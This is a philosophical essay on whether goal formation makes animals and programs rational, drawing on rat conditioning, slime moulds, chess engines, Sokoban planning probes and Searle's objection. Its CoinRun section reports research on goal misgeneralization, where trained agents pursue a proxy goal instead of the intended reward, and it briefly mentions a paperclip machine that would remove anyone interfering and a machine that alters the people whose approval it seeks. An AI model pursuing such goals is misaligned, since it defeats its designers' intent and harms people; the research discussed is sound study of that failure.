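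In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Both groups had been ill, so illness by itself can't explain the difference.

The lever produced nothing during the test, so the rats had to rely on what they already knew. If it had delivered pellets, the experimental rats could have learned then that pressing it brought something nasty. According to an older theory, reward only strengthens a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, and the animal stores nothing about the reward itself. On this theory, the two groups should have pressed equally often. They didn't, so the rats must have stored something about which food went with the lever.

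This doesn't quite show that the rats pressed the lever in order to get the food. The lever may have reminded them of a food that now disgusted them, and so put them off touching it. Dickinson's other test addresses this kind of possibility by requiring that the animal be able to learn the change if an experimenter makes the food depend on a different action. Dickinson argues that rats can. Okasha thinks this requirement is too strong, since an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn which of its actions causes what.

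### When pressing becomes a habit

The result depends on how much the rats have practised. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. The overtrained rats were working for food they would have refused to eat. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit.

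Dickinson argued in 1985 that rats form habits because they stop experiencing a connection between pressing more and getting more food, not because of the number of rewards itself. Early in training, a rat presses often in some minutes and rarely in others, and gets more food when it presses more. Later it presses at a steady, high rate, so it has no slow minutes to compare with fast ones. As evidence, he noted that rats could form habits after little training if the experimenter made their food depend only weakly on how fast they pressed.

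This explanation fits experiments in which young children performed simple actions to watch cartoon clips. Klossek and colleagues (2011) trained some of the children with two actions available at once and others with only one at a time, and matched the two groups on how often each action occurred. They then showed each child one of the clips until the child tired of it. Children who had been choosing between the actions now preferred the one that produced the other clip, while the rest chose both equally often.

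So the same movement, a paw pushing down a lever, can be the pursuit of a goal in one rat and a habit in another. Observing behaviour on a single occasion therefore isn't enough to tell whether a system meets the sufficiency claim's third condition, acting on the goal selected. It is also unclear what to call the overtrained rat. If habits fall outside the pursuit of goals, its pressing is arational, like a sneeze. If the rat's own aversion still counts as a standard for its behaviour, the pressing is irrational. When people drive to their old office by mistake, most would call it absent-minded before calling it arational or irrational.

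Butlin would say that the overtrained rat still has a goal in his sense, because it learned to press by being rewarded for pressing. He says explicitly that his account is not meant to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. His notion of a goal fits the weaker reading of the sufficiency claim, which requires only that a system be open to assessment. Dickinson's notion fits better with the idea of acting *on* a goal.

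### How a food stops being worth getting

Balleine and Dickinson then asked how illness changes a food's value to a rat. The rat might learn that the food predicts illness and stop working for it at once. Or the illness might leave a hidden association, so that the rat discovers the food is disgusting only when it next tastes it. This second experience can happen to people too. Someone who falls ill the night after first eating oysters might order them again a week later and find the first mouthful disgusting.

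To compare the two explanations, Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar water in a single session, then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride, either immediately or after a delay. Only some of the rats tasted the sugar water again before the test. Among the rats injected immediately, only those that had tasted it again pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning, in which a rat learns what an outcome is worth to it by consuming it.

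Incentive learning also applies to increases in value. In another experiment, Balleine (1992) trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a new food. Making them hungry before the test had no detectable effect on how fast they pressed, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Hunger didn't make the food a stronger goal until the rats had learned that it was good to eat when hungry.

Rescorla (1992, 1994) found evidence against incentive learning. His hungry rats pressed a lever for one outcome and pulled a chain for another. After one outcome was paired with illness once, they performed the action that had produced it less often, without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depended on how close the action was to the reward. Rescorla's rats had no panel to push, but rats in Balleine and colleagues' earlier studies had to press a lever and then push open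 a panel to reach the food, and illness had immediately reduced the panel-pushing.

They tested this with sixteen rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Eight rats received the injection immediately after the session, and eight received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sugar. The next day, when neither action produced anything, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second less often. In another experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it made them perform the first action less often but didn't affect the second.

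These rats kept performing an action that was useful only because it allowed the next action to produce a reward, yet they performed that next action less. This makes little sense as a plan for the whole sequence. At least two processes seem to control the sequence, and they can assign different values to the same reward. Each process responds to what it has registered, so one might say that the rats were acting reasonably on outdated information. A person who orders oysters a second time hasn't made an error of reasoning either.

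Incentive learning brings the rat closer to meeting the first condition, goal formation, than any other animal in this sequence. The rat's experience changes which outcomes it will work for, and it can acquire a goal it did not have before. The experiments don't show that the rat reasons or that it could tell if its values were out of date.

### Three standards for one animal

Kacelnik distinguished three notions of rationality that apply to different things, so whether a rat is rational depends on which one is meant. An animal has PP-rationality, named after philosophers and psychologists, if it reaches its beliefs or actions by reasoning. E-rationality, the economists' notion, requires choices consistent enough that the animal could be maximising some single quantity. B-rationality, the biologists' notion, requires behaviour that maximises fitness in the conditions in which the behaviour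 evolved. Fitness is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an animal leaves to later generations.

An animal can meet one of these standards and fail another. If it always preferred saccharin to nourishing food, it would be consistent but would starve. It could also reason carefully from false beliefs and die as a result. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio with showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to be adaptive.

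It is harder to see how inconsistent choices could be good for an animal. Suppose it can eat a small nut, which takes one minute and gives 3 units of energy, or a large one, which takes two minutes and gives 5. It expects to find 1.5 units a minute afterwards. Over two minutes, the small nut is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 units, so the animal takes the large one. Now add a seed that takes one minute and gives only 1 unit. The seed itself is not worth eating, but such seeds grow where food is plentiful, so the animal now expects 2.5 units a minute:

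small nut: 3 + 2.5 = 5.5

large nut: 5

seed: 1 + 2.5 = 3.5

The animal switches to the small nut because of a seed that it doesn't eat. This breaks what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a worse option should not change the preference between two others. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) makes the general point that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can break this principle, because the food in view, even food it doesn't eat, can indicate what food will soon be available. Such an animal can even have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

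### A slime mould's choice

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, found the same kind of inconsistency in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*. It is a single cell with many nuclei and no brain, and it can grow large enough to cover a plate. It spreads in a network of tubes, thickens those that reach food, and withdraws from places where it found none. It also avoids light, so an experimenter can make it choose between better food and a darker place.

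Latty and Beekman offered a slime mould food containing 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in bright light. According to *Slime molds and the independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2018), which draws on a book by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, the slime mould found these two about equally attractive. The experimenters then added 1% oatmeal in the dark, which is clearly worse than 3% in the dark. The slime mould now chose the 3% food more than three times as often as the 5% food. People behave similarly when a shop adds an overpriced version of one product to make the original look like good value. However, the slime mould's preferences in the same study did form a consistent ranking from best to worst.

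One explanation is that the slime mould compares its options with each other and has no fixed value for each. Another is positive feedback in how it grows. A tube that reaches food carries more flow, which brings more growth, which increases the flow again, so a small early advantage could become a large one. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* traces the inconsistency to this kind of feedback. If so, the inconsistency may be a side effect of a method that usually finds good food quickly, rather than a mistake in reasoning.

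The slime mould fails the economists' standard in this experiment and shows no sign of reasoning, but its behaviour may still be adaptive. Does it also select between goals? *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research, defines decision-making as any selection from a set of alternatives based on features that the organism can perceive. The slime mould decides by that definition, and it can also combine information over time. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016, *Decision-making without a brain*) gave it a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which an animal has to sample two options repeatedly to find out which gives more reward. They found that it compared the options and integrated what it had sampled. A December 2025 review, *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, discusses similar behaviour in other single cells and in pea plants.

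The slime mould's inconsistency is not enough to show that one can assess it as rational or irrational, though a defender of the sufficiency claim might take it as evidence. The outcomes of a badly made roulette wheel can also break an economist's consistency axiom, and that does not make the wheel irrational. Whether the slime mould can be irrational depends on whether it has goals. It seeks food and avoids light, and it trades one against the other, but there is little evidence that it formed either goal.

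### Tomasello's sequence

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks rationality requires much more than pursuing goals. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he describes four kinds of agent, which he thinks appeared one after another in human ancestry. He uses living lizards as a model for goal-directed agents, which look for opportunities to reach a goal and can hold back an action when the moment is wrong. Intentional agents are mammals such as squirrels. A squirrel at a gap between branches can imagine both jumping and going around, and choose before it moves. Rational agents are the great apes, which also understand causes and can monitor and evaluate their own decision-making. Normative agents are humans, who form goals together and hold each other to shared standards.

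The rat belongs with the squirrel in Tomasello's scheme. It can meet all three conditions of the sufficiency claim, at least when it hasn't been overtrained, but Tomasello would still not call it rational. He thinks it cannot reflect on whether its decision is a good one.

Recent evidence suggests that apes have something like this capacity. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees evidence about which of two containers held food, let them choose, and then gave them evidence for the other container. The chimpanzees changed their choice when the new evidence was stronger and generally kept it when the new evidence was weaker. They also considered signs that earlier evidence had been misleading. An animal that only followed the latest cue would not do this, and the researchers concluded that the chimpanzees were weighing the evidence.

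The step from intentional to rational agents may be less sharp than Tomasello's sequence suggests. Rats also seem to understand something about causes. Blaisdell and colleagues reported in 2006 that rats learned that a light came before a tone and before food. When the rats later heard the tone, they looked for food, as if the light must have come on. When they produced the tone themselves by pressing a lever, they looked less often, as they would if they understood that the lever, not the light, had caused it. Psychologists dispute whether this is reasoning, but it is the kind of ability that Tomasello reserves for apes. Okasha is also sympathetic to Dennett's view that there is no sharp line between having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them, though he adds that there can still be clear cases on either side.

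Part of the disagreement is about what "rational" means. Tomasello uses it for a way of deciding, much as Kacelnik's philosophers and psychologists do, and a rat may well lack that ability. The weaker reading of the sufficiency claim requires only that an agent be open to assessment, even if it can't assess itself. A four-year-old who hides behind a curtain with her feet showing has chosen a poor means to her goal, whether or not she can reflect on that choice.

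The chimpanzee experiment also tested beliefs about where the food was. It gave the chimpanzees no reason to reconsider whether they wanted the food. If reflection makes an ape rational, the reflection in this case was about how to reach a goal, and the goal itself was given, as it was for the rat.

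## Goals in game-playing programs

A chess program plays for the same outcome in every game, unlike a rat, whose experience can change which outcomes it will work for. If such a program forms goals, they must be subgoals that it finds in pursuing checkmate. How it finds them depends on its design, and in some designs it is hard to identify anything in the program as a subgoal.

### Searching a tree

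A classical chess program builds a tree of positions by generating every legal move, then every legal reply, and so on to a chosen depth. Most lines of play don't reach checkmate at that depth, so the program uses an evaluation function, a formula written by a programmer, to estimate how good the last positions are. The simplest formula adds up piece values: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Stockfish 8, a strong program of this type, also scored features such as king safety and threats.

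The program then works backwards from these numbers. On the program's turn, a position gets the score of the best available move. On the opponent's turn, it gets the score of the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program is playing White and can either move a knight or take a pawn with the queen. After the knight move, Black's best reply leaves the material level, so the move scores 0. After the capture, most replies leave White a pawn up, but one takes the queen and leaves White 8 points down. The capture therefore scores −8, and the program moves the knight. After finding the reply that takes the queen, the program can skip Black's other replies, because none of them could raise the capture's score above −8. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets a program search much deeper in the same time.

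Checkmate scores more than any number of pieces, so the same procedure will give up a queen if the tree contains a forced mate that starts with the sacrifice. The sacrifice may draw the opposing king into the open, but the program stores moves and scores and doesn't have to represent exposing the king as a subgoal. A person who looks at the best line can see that the king ends up exposed, and would naturally call that a subgoal.

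The program is also not committed to that line, because it searches again after each reply. This can cause the same trouble the animal had at the pond. If every checkmate scored the same, a program that could force mate in three moves might make a waiting move that still allowed mate in three, and do the same on its next turn. Programmers prevent this by scoring faster mates higher.

### AlphaZero's rule

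AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, has no handwritten evaluation function. It has a neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output predicts the result of the game. The program uses both to decide which lines to explore, so it can ignore most of the tree. Each exploration follows one line of moves until it reaches a new position, where the network makes its predictions. At every step along the way, the program takes the move with the highest value of

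Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average predicted result of the lines the search has explored through that move, and P is the move's probability from the policy output. n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and N is the total for all moves in the position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 40 explorations from a position. It has tried one move 30 times, with an average result of 0.5 and a probability of 0.2. It has tried another only 10 times, with an average of 0.4 and a probability of 0.6. Their scores are

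first move: 0.5 + 0.2 × √40 / 31 ≈ 0.54

second move: 0.4 + 0.6 × √40 / 11 ≈ 0.745

The program explores the second move next, although the first has done better so far. If the second move's average stays at 0.4, the program will try that move 20 more times before the first move has the higher score again. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same design, learns from games against itself. Training moves the network's policy output towards the share of tries the search gave each move, and its value output towards the game's final result. The network gradually learns to predict what a search would find, which improves the next search.

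Programmers supply the rules of chess, the numbers for a win, a draw and a loss, the selection rule and the constant c. The program derives everything else, including how much a queen is worth and when to give one up. It stores a value for positions that lead to a win, much as the agent on its way to food stored a value for reaching the door. But winning never competes with another final goal, and nothing the program learns can change what counts as a win. (Searle would not even grant that winning is the program's goal, since he denies that chess computers have motives.)

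### Look-ahead inside a network

Leela's network plays well even with the search switched off. It computes a probability for each move in a single pass, and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It might do this by recognising patterns, as a player can see that a knight attacks two pieces without working out what happens next, or it might have learned to look ahead.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chess network looks ahead, using puzzles with a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the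 numbers for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the rook has not yet moved there.

The researchers made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the altered board. When they did this in layer 10 of 15 for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example, counting each player's turn as a move), the average effect was large enough to lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

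Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind in the network, lowered the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to read the third move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for classifiers trained on a copy of the network with random settings.

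These tests covered only difficult puzzles that the network had solved, and followed one line of play in each. Cruz (2025) extended them in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

But the network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was still working in these puzzles. The right answer involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the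 network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They concluded that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solution.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its tries to the right move, so training does not explain the network's wrong choices. The network's value output also rated the position after the right move above the position after the chosen one in 97.0% of the puzzles. One part of the network therefore rates the winning move higher while another part selects a different one, much as the rats' two actions in a sequence reflected different values for the same food. This makes the third condition of the sufficiency claim, acting on the goal selected, harder to apply, because a program may contain several evaluations, only one of which determines what it does.

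### Plans for pushing boxes

Sokoban offers a better chance of finding a subgoal inside a program. The player moves around an 8 × 8 grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. A bad push can make the level impossible to finish. Each box could go to any of several targets, so the player has to decide which box goes where.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a program that had learned Sokoban by trial and error over 250 million steps, without being given a search procedure or an explicit model of the game. The researchers guessed that, for each square, the program stored the direction from which it would next step onto the square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They trained simple classifiers to read both directions from the program's internal numbers. These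 did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The program changed its routes as it computed. It seemed to extend them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels it replaced a short, impossible route with a longer one. In others it changed which target a box was heading for. When the researchers made the program stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its routes became more accurate.

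The researchers then changed the plans directly. They designed levels in which the program could take either a short or a long path to the boxes, and it normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the internal numbers for the squares on the short path, and they also added the pattern for a first step onto the long path. In a second set of levels, they did the same with a box's route. Each set had 200 levels, and an intervention succeeded only if the program solved the level by the longer route. The table gives the range of success rates across the program's three layers.

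| What the researchers redirected | Patterns from trained classifiers | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is good evidence that a trained program can form and select subgoals. During play, the program forms an intended target for a box, can replace it with another, and uses it to direct what it does next. Hommel worried that the goals of Braitenberg's vehicles might exist only in the observer's head. Here, something in the program corresponds to the subgoal, and changing it changes the behaviour. The evidence doesn't extend to final goals, since the interventions changed only how the program got the boxes onto the targets.

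### The coin at the end of the level

AlphaZero gets its reward for winning in every game, so it is hard to tell whether its goal is the same as its reward. A clearer case is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on many different CoinRun levels. The program got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, the researchers put it in a random place that the character could reach.

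The trained program still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It had learned a goal that earned full reward in training but little in the test. The researchers called this "goal misgeneralization" and distinguished it from a failure of skill, in which the program would have died or got stuck.

To find out whether the program was heading for the wall or just going right, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which it could pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The program also had a "critic", a part that estimates future reward and guides the learning of the part that acts. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, although the reward was for the coin and the program kept going past the wall.

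In another game, the program earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the program still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys, originally a means of opening chests, seems to have become a goal in itself.

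Variety in training can prevent this. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the program went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for a program to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes another program that learned to pursue the coin. The program kept learning in the changed levels but received no information about reward there.

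*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why the wrong goal can survive training. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the same corner in 999 levels out of 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses only about 0.1% of the possible reward on average, so training that maximises average reward does little to correct it. The paper proposes training the program to minimise its regret in the kind of level where its regret is largest. Regret is the difference between the most reward the program could have earned and the reward it did earn. The mouse's regret is large in the one level where the cheese is elsewhere. The paper proves that a program trained almost perfectly by this standard would avoid the problem.

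Whether the CoinRun program formed the goal of going right, and so meets the first condition, depends on whether "the system" includes the procedure that trained it. Training produced a goal that the program didn't have before and that no programmer intended, so if the system includes the training procedure, it formed a goal. But the finished program no longer learns, and it will run to the right however many coins it misses. A rat can still learn, so an illness can change what it will press a lever for. Considered apart from its training procedure, the program is more like an organism whose genes fixed its goals.

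### Can narrow desires produce broad ones?

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that AlphaZero could not acquire goals beyond its game by continuing to learn, however good it became at chess. They were responding to a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a specialised program improves itself and begins to act as a general agent. They define an agent as desiring something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that thing about, and they don't require the agent to be conscious.

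Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive. If the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, this desire produces a new one, to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire to get chess pieces into a winning position can only produce desires about the board, such as moving a pawn from d2 to d3. They say AlphaZero doesn't have the broader desire to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

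Their argument starts from the premise that observation can correct beliefs but not desires. Someone who thinks it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but she can't find out that way whether to want rain. So they think a new desire has to come either from a desire the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. They also claim that a desire cannot produce one more productive than itself. It follows that a program whose desires all concern chess will never desire anything else unless something outside it intervenes.

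The second claim seems to have obvious counterexamples. A collector who wants one particular stamp may come to want money, and money is useful in far more situations than the stamp. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that the desire for the stamp was productive all along, because it could produce the desire for money. They say something similar about a machine that wants to maximise the number of paper clips. A machine that knew enough could derive from this narrow-sounding goal a desire to get rid of anyone who might interfere.

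This reply makes the claim close to true by definition, since any desire that can produce a broad desire now counts as broad. The argument then depends on whether AlphaZero's desire is narrow, and its behaviour can't settle that. Because AlphaZero can only represent board positions and make moves, a version that wanted to win matches in the broad sense would play the same games as one that only wanted to arrange the pieces. AlphaZero may be limited to chess more by what it can believe and do than by what it wants.

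Jebari and Lundborg consider a related objection about machines that act in the physical world. A robot lawnmower might learn that sticks get in its way, and so come to want to remove the tree that drops them. They answer that such machines have much narrower desires than people suppose. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may seem to want a clean room, but it is only programmed to turn at a random angle when it bumps into something. This is a fair point about the vacuum cleaner, but it doesn't show that every machine is built this way.

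Even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't count against the sufficiency claim, which doesn't require broad goals. The rabbit didn't choose its hunger, which also came from outside. The rabbit differs from AlphaZero in how many situations its desires apply to.

### Games without instructions

Jebari and Lundborg observed that a chess program would need new reward rules before it could learn Tetris. A newer set of games, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), tests whether programs can handle unfamiliar games without such a change. Each game appears as a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, which changes when the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The games use no words or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or how to win.

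The Foundation includes "goal-setting" among the four abilities it wants to test, and says the player must decide what to aim for using its "own intrinsic drive" and cues from the game. However, it gives every model the same prompt, which includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." The models still have to discover what counts as winning, but the Foundation has already told them to pursue it.

Scores depend on efficiency. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 moves and a program takes 100, the program scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game contributes only a fifteenth of the game's score. The best score at release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to the April 2026 revision of the Foundation's paper. A program could get this score by finishing only the first level of about 4 of the 55 test games, as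 efficiently as a good human player. About ten people tried each game, and at least two of them fully solved it.

The Foundation measured this score without a harness, software that connects a model to a game and manages what the model sees. It tested every model the same way, with no added tools, so the scores would be comparable. A harness can help because a long series of large grids soon fills the space a model has for earlier information. Researchers at Duke University built one that lets a model run code to pick out what it needs from its past moves. With this harness, a model solved all three of the first public games in about as many moves as people take. Settings can also make a large difference. *DiG-bench* (2026) cites a July post by Bigio and Sanders of OpenAI, "How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark".

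A harness can also contain a strategy that people worked out for particular games. The Foundation's paper reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. Some of the ability to find the goal may therefore belong to the model and some to the software around it, which is another reason to be clear about what "the system" includes.

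These results make Jebari and Lundborg's description of machines look dated, because a single model can now play several unfamiliar games without new reward rules for each. But they don't refute the main argument, because Opus 4.6's developers trained it to do many kinds of task, and Jebari and Lundborg would count that as an outside influence. A counterexample would have to be a program that started with narrow desires, as a chess program does, and acquired broad ones without such help.

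### Finding out how to win

A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to find out what counts as winning, whereas AlphaZero is given rules that specify which positions are wins. Suppose the player happens to move a blue square onto a red one and the level ends. On the next level, it tries to bring the two together again. It now has a new goal, which it formed from its own experience of the game.

But bringing the squares together is still a subgoal. The player does it because it believes that doing so wins the level, and if the next level doesn't end when the squares meet, it will try something else. The player has worked out how to win, but it has not thereby chosen winning as its goal.

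A program would come closer to choosing a final goal if it learned how to win and then used its moves to make a symmetrical pattern instead. An autotelic agent, which sets its own tasks, might do this. It would score zero for the level, the same as a program that never understood the game. ARC-AGI-3 can therefore measure how well a program discovers a goal that someone else has fixed, but not whether it can choose another.

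Some of the human players may have had another goal. The Foundation paid them $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. A few rushed through the games and abandoned hard ones to try more easy ones. The Foundation thought they had misunderstood the payment scheme and excluded their sessions, but they may have understood it and cared more about the $5 than about winning a difficult game.

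## Whether a system's goals are its own

Paid players of the ARC-AGI-3 games could care more about the money than about winning, but AlphaZero can't depart from its makers' idea of a win. It is tempting to conclude that winning is only the programmers' goal, and that the program has no goals at all. This suggests an objection to the sufficiency claim:

1. A program's goals exist only in the descriptions that its makers or observers give of it.
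2. Something that exists only in a description can't make a system rational.
3. So forming and selecting goals doesn't make a program rational.

The objection doesn't apply to animals. But if it succeeds, it matters a great deal whether evolution or a programmer built a system. That would contradict the sufficiency claim.

Dennett rejects the objection, but his *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) illustrates its first premise well. It describes a drinks machine with a device that accepts American quarters and rejects other objects. Panama once minted a coin, the quarter-balboa, that such devices can't distinguish from a quarter. If a drinks company in Panama starts using the device unchanged, each coin still puts it in the same physical state as before. But the quarter-balboa, which would have been a fake in Chicago, is now the right coin, and the American quarter is the fake. The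 device's task, and so what counts as its mistakes, depends on what its owners want from it.

The second premise also seems plausible. Saying that a weathervane wants to face the wind doesn't give it a desire or make its turning a sensible choice.

### Searle on real motivation

The best-known version of the objection comes from Searle's article "What Your Computer Can't Know", published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. He was reviewing two books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns that machines more intelligent than people might destroy us. Searle did not consider this a real danger, because he thought such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

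Searle's argument uses a distinction that Ned O'Gorman explained in The Hedgehog Review (2014). Searle calls money and marriage observer-relative because they exist only because people have certain attitudes, whereas mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks about them. He thinks a machine's computation is observer-relative too. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, an online summary of the article, repeats his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4. The output has no significance until a person interprets it. The same would apply to a chess program. Someone who had never heard of chess could use the program's output to choose the notes of a tune, and the chip would do exactly what it does now.

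Searle thinks that real motivation needs consciousness. He grants that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying a plane or winning at chess. But people who fear a malicious machine assume that its malice is real, and he thinks it can't be without consciousness. According to a review of one of his books in The New York Review of Books, he holds more generally that every mental phenomenon is either conscious or potentially conscious. A woman who wants to see Venice still wants to see it during dreamless sleep, because she can become conscious of the wish when she wakes. On this view, if a chess program can never be conscious of wanting to win, it doesn't want to win.

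Searle thinks people may one day build a conscious artificial brain, so he doesn't object to machines because people make them. He compares such a brain to an artificial heart, which pumps blood, whereas a computer model of a heart only simulates pumping. O'Gorman replies that even an artificial heart duplicates only some of what a heart does, since it can't skip a beat in terror. So Searle has to say which of a brain's powers a machine must duplicate to have goals. He would say consciousness. Someone else might say the power to organise behaviour around an outcome, which chess programs already have.

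In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) argued against Searle that the danger of artificial intelligence lies in its behaviour, so it is irrelevant whether a machine is conscious. A self-driving car can kill someone without malice. A more capable machine might delude itself about its surroundings or alter the people whose approval it was meant to earn.

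Hibbard is right about danger, but his reply doesn't refute either premise of the objection. A landslide is dangerous too, and nobody thinks it has goals. The sufficiency claim is about the processes behind behaviour, so someone who accepts it can't extend Hibbard's reply by saying that rationality, like danger, lies entirely in behaviour.

### Goals that nobody described

The first premise fits the drinks machine better than it fits some trained programs. The researchers who trained the CoinRun program would naturally have described its goal as reaching the coin, but it had learned to go right. Searle could reply that people can also be wrong about observer-relative things, as when a tourist misjudges the value of a banknote. But the tourist is wrong because other people value the note differently. Nobody had assigned the program the goal of going right, or used it for that purpose, so it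 is hard to see whose attitudes could have given it this goal.

The Sokoban program is a stronger case, because researchers could send its boxes along a different route by changing its internal numbers. Searle would presumably answer that these numbers are only physical states, which the researchers chose to read as a plan. Preston quotes him as saying that something is a symbol only relative to someone who gives it a symbolic interpretation. That may be true of symbols, but whether a system has a goal, in the sense defined earlier, depends on what causes what, and the numbers would lead the boxes to the same targets even if nobody were there to interpret them.

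The objection therefore depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is an outcome around which a system organises its behaviour, premise 1 is false of some programs. If having a goal also requires being able to want the outcome consciously, premise 1 may be true, but the objection then needs a further argument that only conscious goals can make a system rational.

Luciano Floridi, who wrote the other book Searle was reviewing, rejected the choice between observer-relative and observer-independent. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it. This makes food relative, but sand is never food, whatever anyone calls it. Goals could be similar. People may describe a program's goal in several ways, depending on their interests, but most descriptions would still be wrong. Floridi doesn't think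 digital systems can think or know anything, so he was not defending machine minds. Searle replied that the information in books, computers and temperature gauges depends on conscious minds.

Searle's example of money also seems to weaken the second premise. Money exists only because of people's attitudes, but a company that can't pay its debts really is insolvent. Being rational could be a status of this kind, in which case a goal that existed only relative to observers might still make a program's sacrifice a good or bad choice. Searle could accept this and say that the program is then rational only for the people who use it, just as a train timetable is informative only for its users.

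### The parity reply

A simpler argument for premise 1 is that a program's goals came from outside it, so they belong to whoever put them there. The parity reply is that evolution put our goals in us, so if we have goals of our own, an outside origin can't be what prevents a program from having them. Jebari and Lundborg also treated both programmers and natural selection as outside sources of desires.

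Dennett supports the parity reply with a thought experiment. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after the capsule. If you build a fixed shelter, someone may put a motorway there. So you build a giant robot that carries the capsule, looks for energy and moves away from danger.

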